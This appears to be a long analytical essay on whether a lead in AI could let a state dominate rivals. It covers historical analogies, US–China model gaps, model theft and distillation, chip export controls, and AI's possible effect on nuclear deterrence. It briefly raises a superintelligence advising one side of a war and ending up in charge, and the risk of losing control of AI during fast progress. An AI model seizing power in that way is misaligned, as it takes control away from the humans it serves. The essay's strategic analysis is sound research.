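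The analogy with AI is imperfect. Atomic bombs couldn't help to design better bombs, but AI might help to design better AI and so extend the leader's advantage. It took years to produce enough uranium and plutonium for a large arsenal, whereas a lab can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has. AI could also help a government to spy on a rival's programme or sabotage it, which might let the government stop the programme without destroying cities. However, the leader's task is harder in AI because its most likely rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union didn't have in 1946.

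### The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. A commenter in Grace's reading group calls this a decisive strategic advantage and notes that Francisco Pizarro defeated the Incas with a similarly small force, so the result was probably not a fluke.

Technology helped the Spaniards a great deal. They had horses, guns, and steel swords and armour, and they built small warships that helped cut off the island city of Tenochtitlan during the final siege. But these weapons were not enough on their own. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of the city and killed hundreds of his men. When he returned, tens of thousands of local fighters came with him, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including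 the emperor Cuitláhuac.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, replied in the same discussion that a superintelligence would have allies too. It might advise one side in a war between humans and end up in charge after it. On this view, the ability to find and exploit a rival's enemies is part of the advantage. Cortés's conquest supports the idea that a small force can take over a divided society. It also suggests that the leader's allies are at risk, since the peoples who helped Cortés came under Spanish rule as well.

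The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is weaker evidence about the effect of a technological gap. Nobody knows how much of the victory was due to steel and how much to smallpox, which the Spaniards had not planned to use. The Aztecs had also never met Europeans and couldn't learn to make steel or breed horses within two years. China and the United States constantly study each other's technology and can copy much of it, so a leader in AI is unlikely to surprise its rival so completely.

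### The 1991 Gulf War

Both sides in the Gulf War had tanks, aircraft and missiles, but the American-led coalition's were far better. The coalition drove Iraq's large army out of Kuwait in about six weeks and lost only a few hundred soldiers. Aschenbrenner uses the war to show what a technological lead can do. *AGI as National Security*, a summary of his argument, estimates the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years and predicts that a lead based on superintelligence would be far more decisive.

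The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that having better versions of the same kinds of technology can decide a battle. But the coalition had other advantages too. Its crews were better trained, it had five months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia without Iraq attacking them, and the open desert suited air power. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition didn't have to consider how a government facing defeat might use them.

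The coalition also had a limited aim. It stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The Gulf War is therefore evidence of a decisive military advantage over one country, which is far less than world domination.

Aschenbrenner's comparison also treats a lead in technology as an equal lead in military strength. If AI made weapons research ten times faster, a two-year lead could produce 20 years' worth of new designs, but the leader would still have to build the weapons and train soldiers to use them. The coalition won its war with weapons it had already built and its soldiers already knew how to use.

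## Whether the first builder can keep its lead

Premise 3 is that the first builder stays ahead long enough to use its advantage. By most independent measures, the best American models of 2026 were four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That is far less than the 20 to 30 year lead that Aschenbrenner says the Gulf War coalition had. Supporters of the premise reply that AI-driven research will make each month of lead worth much more.

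### The gap in 2026

Evaluators measure how many months a Chinese model trails American ones by finding when an American model first matched its score. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

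In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April, was about eight months behind the frontier. Its next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December, a gap of six months. In hacking and other cyber skills, GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model only four months older. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of 4.3 months in those skills, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

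Other measures suggest that there is hardly any gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the best public American models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, by the count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

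The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 both scored about 91 percent on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private so that no developer can train on it, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 61 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. Kimi K3 also did much worse than the best American models on harder cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Asked to write working attacks on a web browser's code, the best American models took full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Long, difficult tasks like these are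 closer to what the strategic argument is about, so the estimates in months are a better guide than the claims of parity.

Both countries' labs have released newer models since these tests. The figures also leave out unreleased models, because CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with the frontier covered only publicly released ones. If an American lab used its best model internally for three months before releasing it, while a Chinese lab released its own at once, a measured gap of six months would mean an actual gap of nine. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but if American labs are ahead, they have more advanced ones to hold back. Unreleased models matter most for premise 3, because a lab can use one to build its successor before anyone outside has seen it.

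### What a six-month lead is worth

If an AI developer stays six months ahead of its rival while both move at twice the normal speed, its lead equals a year of normal progress. At ten times the normal speed, it equals five years.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. A six-month lead is therefore 7 points at that speed, 14 at double speed and 70 at tenfold speed. About 16 points separate OpenAI's o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models, from GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, so a 70-point lead would be more than four times that gap.

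When AI progress speeds up, the number of months by which a rival trails can shrink even if the capability gap does not. This may already be happening on a small scale. The four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, a gain that would take almost seven months at 14 points a year. This is a rough comparison of two averages, based on a few models, but it fits METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed.

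The calculation assumes that the rival stays six months behind on the calendar. This holds if each lab's own AI drives its progress, because the rival will then speed up in the same way six months later. The rival will fall further behind if it lacks the chips to speed up as much, and will catch up if it can use the leader's discoveries.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, which gave the best-known defence of premise 3 without a sudden leap, started from a forecast by one of the premise's critics. Paul Christiano expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many competing projects and no sudden jumps, but to run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted that for the sake of argument and reasoned as follows:

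1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could probably have taken over the world.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would be worth as much.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and one could well arise in AI.
4. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years, because a company can guard its ideas better than a whole economy can.

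He later found what he called a "big mistake" in the last step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One counts the ideas that only the leader has. The other counts the time the rival needs to find them:

lead in years = ideas the rival lacks / ideas the rival gains per year

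Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 a year, so the lead is three years. If discoveries that everyone can use make both ten times faster, the rival gains those 30 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks greatly.

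A reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the number of ideas rather than on time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and said a better model would probably start from that assumption. If so, a speed-up that everyone shares neither helps nor hurts the leader. The leader in the example still has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, which is three years of progress at the old pace but only a tenth of what is needed in step 1. A gradual takeoff can make a modest lead decisive only if much of the acceleration comes from something that the leader has and its rivals don't.

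AI that does AI research could help the first builder keep its lead, since a lab's best model may speed up only that lab. Kokotajlo thinks that if a single company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He also expects spying and leaks to speed up less than research does. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but not that a company could. His agreement about major powers matters because premise 3 is usually about states.

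### How rivals catch up

**Stealing the model.** *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a security scale on which level 5 can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. It reports that experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and that no quick fix could get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the big labs assume the Chinese government has probably penetrated them already. His account is second-hand, and breaking into a network is not the same as taking the model's weights. But the weights would be easy to carry. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, which would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each.

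A thief that steals the leader's model and has engineers who can run it draws level on the day of the theft. If AI does the research by then, the thief also gains the leader's AI researchers, but its progress from there depends on how many chips it has. Suppose it has a fifth as many as the leader, roughly China's position relative to the United States in 2025, and AI does all the research on both sides. If research speed is proportional to chips, the thief would complete about ten weeks' worth of the leader's research in the first year and end the year nearly ten months' worth behind. It would have to keep stealing newer models to stay level.

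Methods are even easier to steal than weights. An engineer who changes jobs can remember how a training technique works, and that may be all a rival with its own chips needs.

**Training on the leader's outputs.** AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, showing that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) has spread from universities into industry. In one early project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from China's Alibaba. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying better engineering, algorithms and data had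 also contributed.

In October 2026, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that Chinese labs were about three to six months behind American ones, and thought the gap could widen to nine months if Chinese labs lost all access to the outputs of American models (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*). The estimate deserves some weight because DeepSeek's staff have no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on American companies in private. It implies that distilling those outputs saves Chinese labs three to six months, which is a lot relative to the current gap but doesn't explain why the gap is so small to begin with.

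Kimi K3's uneven results may be a sign of distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the cyber tests support the accusation. A model trained on another model's answers would probably be weakest on subjects where the original model refuses to help, and American companies block many requests about hacking. But Moonshot could have got the same results by concentrating on other skills.

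**Published research and open weights.** Researchers publish many of their methods, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that skilled staff still moved between leading labs and countries. Open-weight releases also let any country with enough chips run the model itself. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights eleven days later. A leader that wanted to dominate the world would therefore have to stay ahead of many countries, each only slightly behind the best open-weight developer.

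Several labs have made similar advances at about the same time. OpenAI and a team using several companies' models were both closing in on the Navier–Stokes problem in the same weeks, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Google DeepMind fell behind in mid-2026 and recovered within months. These cases are better evidence about companies than about countries, since all three firms are based in the United States or owned by an American group. But an American lead is harder to protect if three labs know nearly the same things, because a foreign spy can choose the one with the weakest security.

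### What keeps a leader ahead

Chips are the leader's most reliable advantage because, unlike models, they can't be copied. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips will provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power in 2026 as those of Huawei, China's main supplier. But Chinese developers have got round American export controls by smuggling Nvidia chips and renting them in other countries. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres, which were vital to training Kimi K3.

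In November 2026, the US government tried to close the second route. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. Johnson (2026) reports that the rule increases scrutiny of sales to data centres run by third parties and requires licences for five more countries. According to Parekh, these are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for access to chips in Indonesia.

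American labs have also begun to guard their outputs more closely. Chinese researchers say new American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give suspicious accounts worse answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that these safeguards helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that the chip rule could push its release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing. The details about both companies come from anonymous people familiar with the matter, but outsiders can easily confirm delayed releases.

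Controls can also push a rival to adapt. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models about three times as large. Now that Nvidia has stopped selling to China, the country has a strong reason to buy from Huawei. If Huawei makes enough good chips, the controls will have helped end the dependence on foreign chips that makes the controls work. That would probably take years, though, and the leader may only need to stay ahead through a short period of very fast progress.

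If the leading lab sells access to its best model, rivals can train their own models on its outputs. Keeping the model private prevents this, but the lab then loses revenue that pays for its chips. Kokotajlo lists this lost revenue among the forces that shorten leads, since competitors who sell their inventions may outgrow one who doesn't. Secrecy costs the lab less if a government pays, or if the lab can earn enough from last year's model while it uses this year's for research.

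An advantage in chips matters more when AI does the research, because chips then determine the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments. As long as people do the research, a country with fewer chips can make up for some of the shortage with more or better scientists.

### The case that no lead will be large enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any country will get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others. They suggest that people who favour racing imagine a level of AI capability that would let a country dominate rivals just one level below. They think it is at least as plausible that progress is continuous and that no single step is decisive. The size of the gap would then matter, so a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

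They then argue that a gap of that size would be hard to open. Extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, so the leader spends more on each advance than a follower spends to catch up, and the follower can also distil or steal the leader's models. A rival that expected to be dominated might sabotage the leader's data centres. Even an intelligence explosion might not help the leader, because very fast progress makes people more likely to lose control of their AI, and then no country would hold the advantage. They say that none of this is conclusive and that it should "modestly" lower the expected benefits of racing.

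The argument from continuous progress is weaker than it looks because the time needed to reach each new level can change. If each level takes six months, a gap of 15 levels amounts to seven and a half years of progress, which is longer than any lab's lead. If AI research speeds up until each level takes two weeks, the same gap is 30 weeks, which is close to the lead American labs have now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms could produce a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, as long as returns don't diminish too quickly. The size of the lead then depends on whether AI improves research faster than further improvements get harder to find.

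Their point about losing control gives a government good reason not to want an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that the gap would be small. A rival could still face an AI far beyond its own, with nobody able to negotiate on that AI's behalf.

Distillation is a weaker objection than it was when they wrote, since American labs can restrict it and seem to have slowed at least one Chinese competitor by doing so. Theft is the strongest objection. A lab can't improve its security from level 3 to level 5 in the few months that a fast takeoff might last. AI will help thieves as well as helping the lab find holes in its own defences. A leader with poor security would have to rely on chips to make up for what was stolen.

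### How long a lead would have to be

| View | Lead it requires | Whether four to eight months is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff | Six months | Roughly, if AI goes from human-level to strongly superhuman within a year |
| Kokotajlo's original argument | 30 years of progress at the speed of the industrial era | Only if progress is 45 to 90 times faster than that |
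| Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen | Three years | No |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Many levels of capability, perhaps 15 | Only if a new level arrives every one to two weeks |
| The threshold reading, with a cyberattack on the rival's AI project | Longer than the attack takes, less the time the rival needs to build a defence | Possibly, if the attack takes only months |

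Nobody has measured progress nearly fast enough for the second or fourth row. At the doubled speed that METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month lead equals one year of normal progress. If the new controls widened the lead to a year, it would equal two years of normal progress. But the lead that matters is the one when the first builder succeeds, and the speed of research and the supply of chips may have changed a great deal by then.

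On present evidence, the United States could expect to have superhuman AI a few months before China, or perhaps a year before if the controls work and nobody steals the model. A government could use that time to break into computer networks or slow a rival's research, but it could not design, build and deploy a new fleet of submarines before the rival had similar AI.

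## Whether a lead in AI could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

A lead of a few months in AI would matter far more if it let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the stakes of the AI competition depend on whether this is possible. As long as a rival can respond to an attack by destroying cities, even a much richer and better-armed country has to limit its demands. If AI removed that ability, the leading country could threaten and dominate its rivals.

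### The argument that it could

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner starts from the speed of research. He imagines billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best human, working on weapons day and night and fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to a sped-up twentieth century, in which an army would go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Robot factories would supply the new weapons in huge numbers.

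Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead was in the Gulf War, and probably decisive even against nuclear weapons. In his scenario, better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, tiny drones would cross the border unseen and sabotage nuclear forces, and missile defences would stop any remaining missiles. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, a lead of months might be enough, because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's armed forces. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he thinks the leader wouldn't need "godlike" advances to win.

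*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls such inventions "superweapons" and divides them by their effect on the nuclear balance. Some would give "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue rivals in most disputes while their nuclear weapons still worked. Examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure, or a new generation of drones. Others would give a "strategic monopoly" by making a rival's nuclear weapons useless. These include sensors that make the ocean transparent, a system that locates every mobile launcher, and a missile shield that works. The paper presents these as possibilities, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks the defeat of nuclear deterrents is likely.

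### Why surviving weapons matter so much

*Second-strike capability* is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. The United States protects this ability by spreading its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also have large trucks that move missiles between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons at almost the same moment, because the rival could fire any that survived.

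The political scientist James Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually won. With nuclear weapons, he writes, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, 2025).

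North Korea is the clearest example of a nuclear-armed state holding off much stronger rivals. It has about 7 percent of the population of the United States, and Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economies at a thousand times the size of North Korea's. The two countries still can't safely invade North Korea or make it give up its weapons. Since a thousandfold economic advantage has not been enough, making the American economy ten times larger with AI would change little by itself.

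To escape this, a leader in AI would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, stop the order to fire them, or shoot them down.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest target. The ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar, so a navy has to search for them mainly by sound, which the water distorts and other noise masks. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide.

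AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and pick out patterns that people miss. Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a country with a large lead in AI could also afford far more sensors. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The country could then afford large groups of satellites to detect submarines, as well as underwater drones to follow them.

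Better software would not remove the physical obstacles to finding submarines. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that underwater drones are small and short of power, and that signals travel badly through water, which makes it hard to send back what the drones find. Watching even the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors. A rival would also destroy or jam any sensors it found near its own coast.

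Hiding submarines costs much less than searching for them. A navy can create a false target by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where their own forces protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that a worried country could put its missile submarines in a large lake, such as Russia's Lake Baikal, where no enemy vessel could follow.

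The Cold War provides some evidence for both sides of this debate. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. The United States held an advantage for years because of its technological lead, but it never came close to being able to destroy all the submarines at once.

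### Finding mobile missiles

A missile launcher on a truck is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where it is, and AI is suited to finding it. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and rivals parade their launchers in public, which provides pictures for training AI. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search, possibly by orders of magnitude.

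Mobile launchers are hard to destroy because they keep moving. As Horowitz explains, somebody has to pass a launcher's position to the attacking forces, which then need time to reach it, and by then it has moved. The attacker must solve this problem for every launcher in a large country at once. The defender can make this harder with simple measures, such as hanging netting over roads, hiding launchers in tunnels and building dummy vehicles. If launchers drive twice as fast, each could be anywhere in an area up to four times as large when the missile arrives.

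AI can also help a country hide its launchers. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) contrasts the fears of Hendrycks and his co-authors with the work of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who expects AI to be a powerful tool for deception, which he calls a "fog of war machine". Hendrycks and his colleagues list such a machine among possible superweapons, but a country with launchers to hide would benefit from it at least as much as one trying to find them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, recommends that the US military use AI for deception.

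This argument is weaker when the gap in AI is large. A defender can't test its decoys against an AI it has never seen, so it might keep relying on decoys that no longer work. The attacker also couldn't be sure whether its AI had identified every decoy or only the obvious ones. The attacker's uncertainty matters more, because a mistake could lead to the destruction of several of its cities.

### Shooting missiles down

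A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China arrives in about half an hour, travelling at up to 20 times the speed of sound. A defence has to detect it, predict its path, tell real warheads from fakes and hit the real ones. As evidence of what better technology can do, Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack of 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent. Those missiles carried ordinary explosives, but if 300 nuclear missiles were stopped at the same rate, three would get through.

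Defending a continent is also much harder than defending a small country. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defense system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might be able to stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks missile defence fails mainly because of its price. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would win.

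Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold or greater cut in the cost of rockets look difficult. He examines two rocket companies that spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on building and launching rockets. If AI made all the research and administration free, rockets would become roughly two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove two thirds to four fifths of the cost of building and launching them. Pimpale argues, however, that the price of bought-in parts also includes a lot of research and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, although its components may be worth only a few thousand.

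Even if interceptors are cheap, cheaper decoys might defeat the defence. A $100,000 interceptor costs a tenth as much as a $1 million missile, but ten times as much as a convincing $10,000 fake warhead. Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival gets similar AI within a year, its missiles and decoys will become cheaper too, long before the leader finishes a project that runs into the mid-2030s.

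Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel under any missile defence. According to Fearon, Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to that project, even though no one has yet built a shield that could stop Russia's missiles.

### Attacking the command system

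A state whose leaders can't send orders might be unable to retaliate even if all its weapons survived. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack on nuclear command networks the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and nobody outside a few governments knows how many flaws those networks contain.

Nuclear command networks are hard to attack for both organisational and technical reasons. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and countries vary the software, frequencies and equipment within their networks so that one failure doesn't disable everything. An attacker would probably have to stay hidden inside the network for a long time, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real network, and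 any copy it built would be only as accurate as its knowledge of the original, whose details are closely guarded.

The cheapest defence is to disconnect important computers from outside networks, creating an *air gap*. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) says an AI would have no reliable way round one. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, did cross an air gap. But it worked over months against a few types of machine, whereas a disarming attack would have to disable a whole command system at a chosen moment.

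Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed, though historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. A successful cyberattack could therefore delay retaliation without preventing it. The delay would help only an attacker that could find and destroy the weapons in the meantime. Pimpale thinks an AI is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, though it might confuse or slow them.

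### Weapons nobody has thought of

Superintelligence might invent something that makes nuclear deterrence obsolete. Aschenbrenner mentions a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons from a distance. Nobody can rule out such inventions, and experts have been wrong about physics before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". A day later, Leo Szilard saw the remark and worked out in outline how a chain reaction could release that power. The first bomb took another 12 years, though for most of that time no government had made it a priority.

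Fearon objects that if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, we can no longer compare policies, because there would be endless threats and no defence against any of them. Racing for such power wouldn't make sense either, because no institution could make it safe to hold, even for one's own government.

He suggests asking what a superintelligence could not do. If a general chooses between two plans by privately tossing a coin, no AI can know the choice in advance, because it lacks the information. The same applies to events that depend on thousands of hidden details. Geist goes further and argues that tracking all of a rival's weapons may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. These limits reduce the worry about unforeseen weapons but don't remove it, because a new weapon might not need perfect prediction.

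### How sure an attacker would have to be

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, far fewer than Russia has. A strike that destroys 99 percent of them leaves two, enough to destroy two cities. If each warhead had the same chance of surviving, independently of the others, the attacker's chance of destroying all 200 would be as follows:

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left out of 200 | Chance that none is left |
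|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 10 | Less than 0.01 percent |
| 99 percent | 2 | 13 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.2 | 82 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 0.02 | 98 percent |

A missile defence would help the attacker. If it stopped nine out of ten surviving warheads, a 99 percent effective strike would have the same result as a 99.9 percent effective strike with no defence. The attacker would still have nearly a one in five chance of losing at least one city.

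In practice, warheads often survive or are destroyed together. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200, so one that escaped could have a whole arsenal on board. An attack that would destroy 99 percent of warheads on average could still have a 1 percent chance of destroying none.

The attacker couldn't measure these probabilities either. It can test a sensor or a missile, but it can't practise destroying all of a major power's nuclear weapons within a few minutes. Thousands of steps would have to work together for the first time on the day of the attack. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to risk the country's cities by attacking.

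Strategists disagree about how valuable an imperfect strike would be. Many academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that stopping the rest would hardly matter. The US government has long followed a policy of *damage limitation*, which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. The best argument that an imperfect capability could still be valuable is that, by reducing the damage a nuclear war would do to the United States, AI could make American threats more believable and let the country bid higher in Fearon's auction without ever attacking. A government might rely on such a capability if it thought a nuclear war had already begun, but it is much harder to imagine one risking two cities to gain power over a rival that wasn't attacking it.

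### When a short lead might be enough

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether the leader can turn AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. The projects Pimpale describes are slow and easy to see. Other countries would watch the satellites go up and have years to build more launchers and decoys.

Better analysis of information the leader already collects would be much harder to notice. A new model might find launchers in old satellite images, and the rival wouldn't know that its hiding places were no longer safe. A lead of four to eight months could plausibly produce such a breakthrough. But the leader would have to attack with the sensors and missiles it already had, and submarines would be easier to find only where those sensors had recorded signals that people couldn't interpret. The leader's commanders would also need time to test the system and change their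 plans. Winter-Levy expects these institutional delays to last longer than the technical ones.

A rival could also respond to a breakthrough it only suspected. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported on RAND workshops whose participants feared that better AI analysis might convince countries their weapons were vulnerable. Those countries could respond by building more decoys or by preparing to launch as soon as their sensors detected an attack. Preparing to launch on warning makes a disarming strike harder, because the missiles could leave their silos before they were hit, but it also makes an accidental war more likely.

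In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors. Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A country that led in AI might therefore frighten its rival into using a faster but less reliable launch system, without gaining the ability to disarm that rival.

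### Winning something less than everything

Superhuman AI could still help in conflicts that don't threaten a nuclear state's survival. Fearon points out that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, long disputed with Armenia. He also thinks AI that improved missile targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. This kind of advantage is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by subnuclear dominance, and it could change who controls a region without allowing anyone to rule the world.

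Weisiger thinks people overestimate even this advantage. In war, each side tries to be unpredictable, which limits what intelligence can achieve. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors wins only a third of the games against someone who chooses at random. Germany's defeat of France in 1940, which looks brilliant in hindsight, depended on the French and British commanders not realising in time where the main attack was. An AI might have found the same plan, but the plan would still have been a gamble.

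The advantage of speed is also limited. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led to new defences, from electronic jamming to simple nets. An army that used AI to fight faster would lose equipment quickly and have to keep replacing it. Weisiger adds that military AI may have blind spots when armies first use it, and that a determined enemy would look for them.

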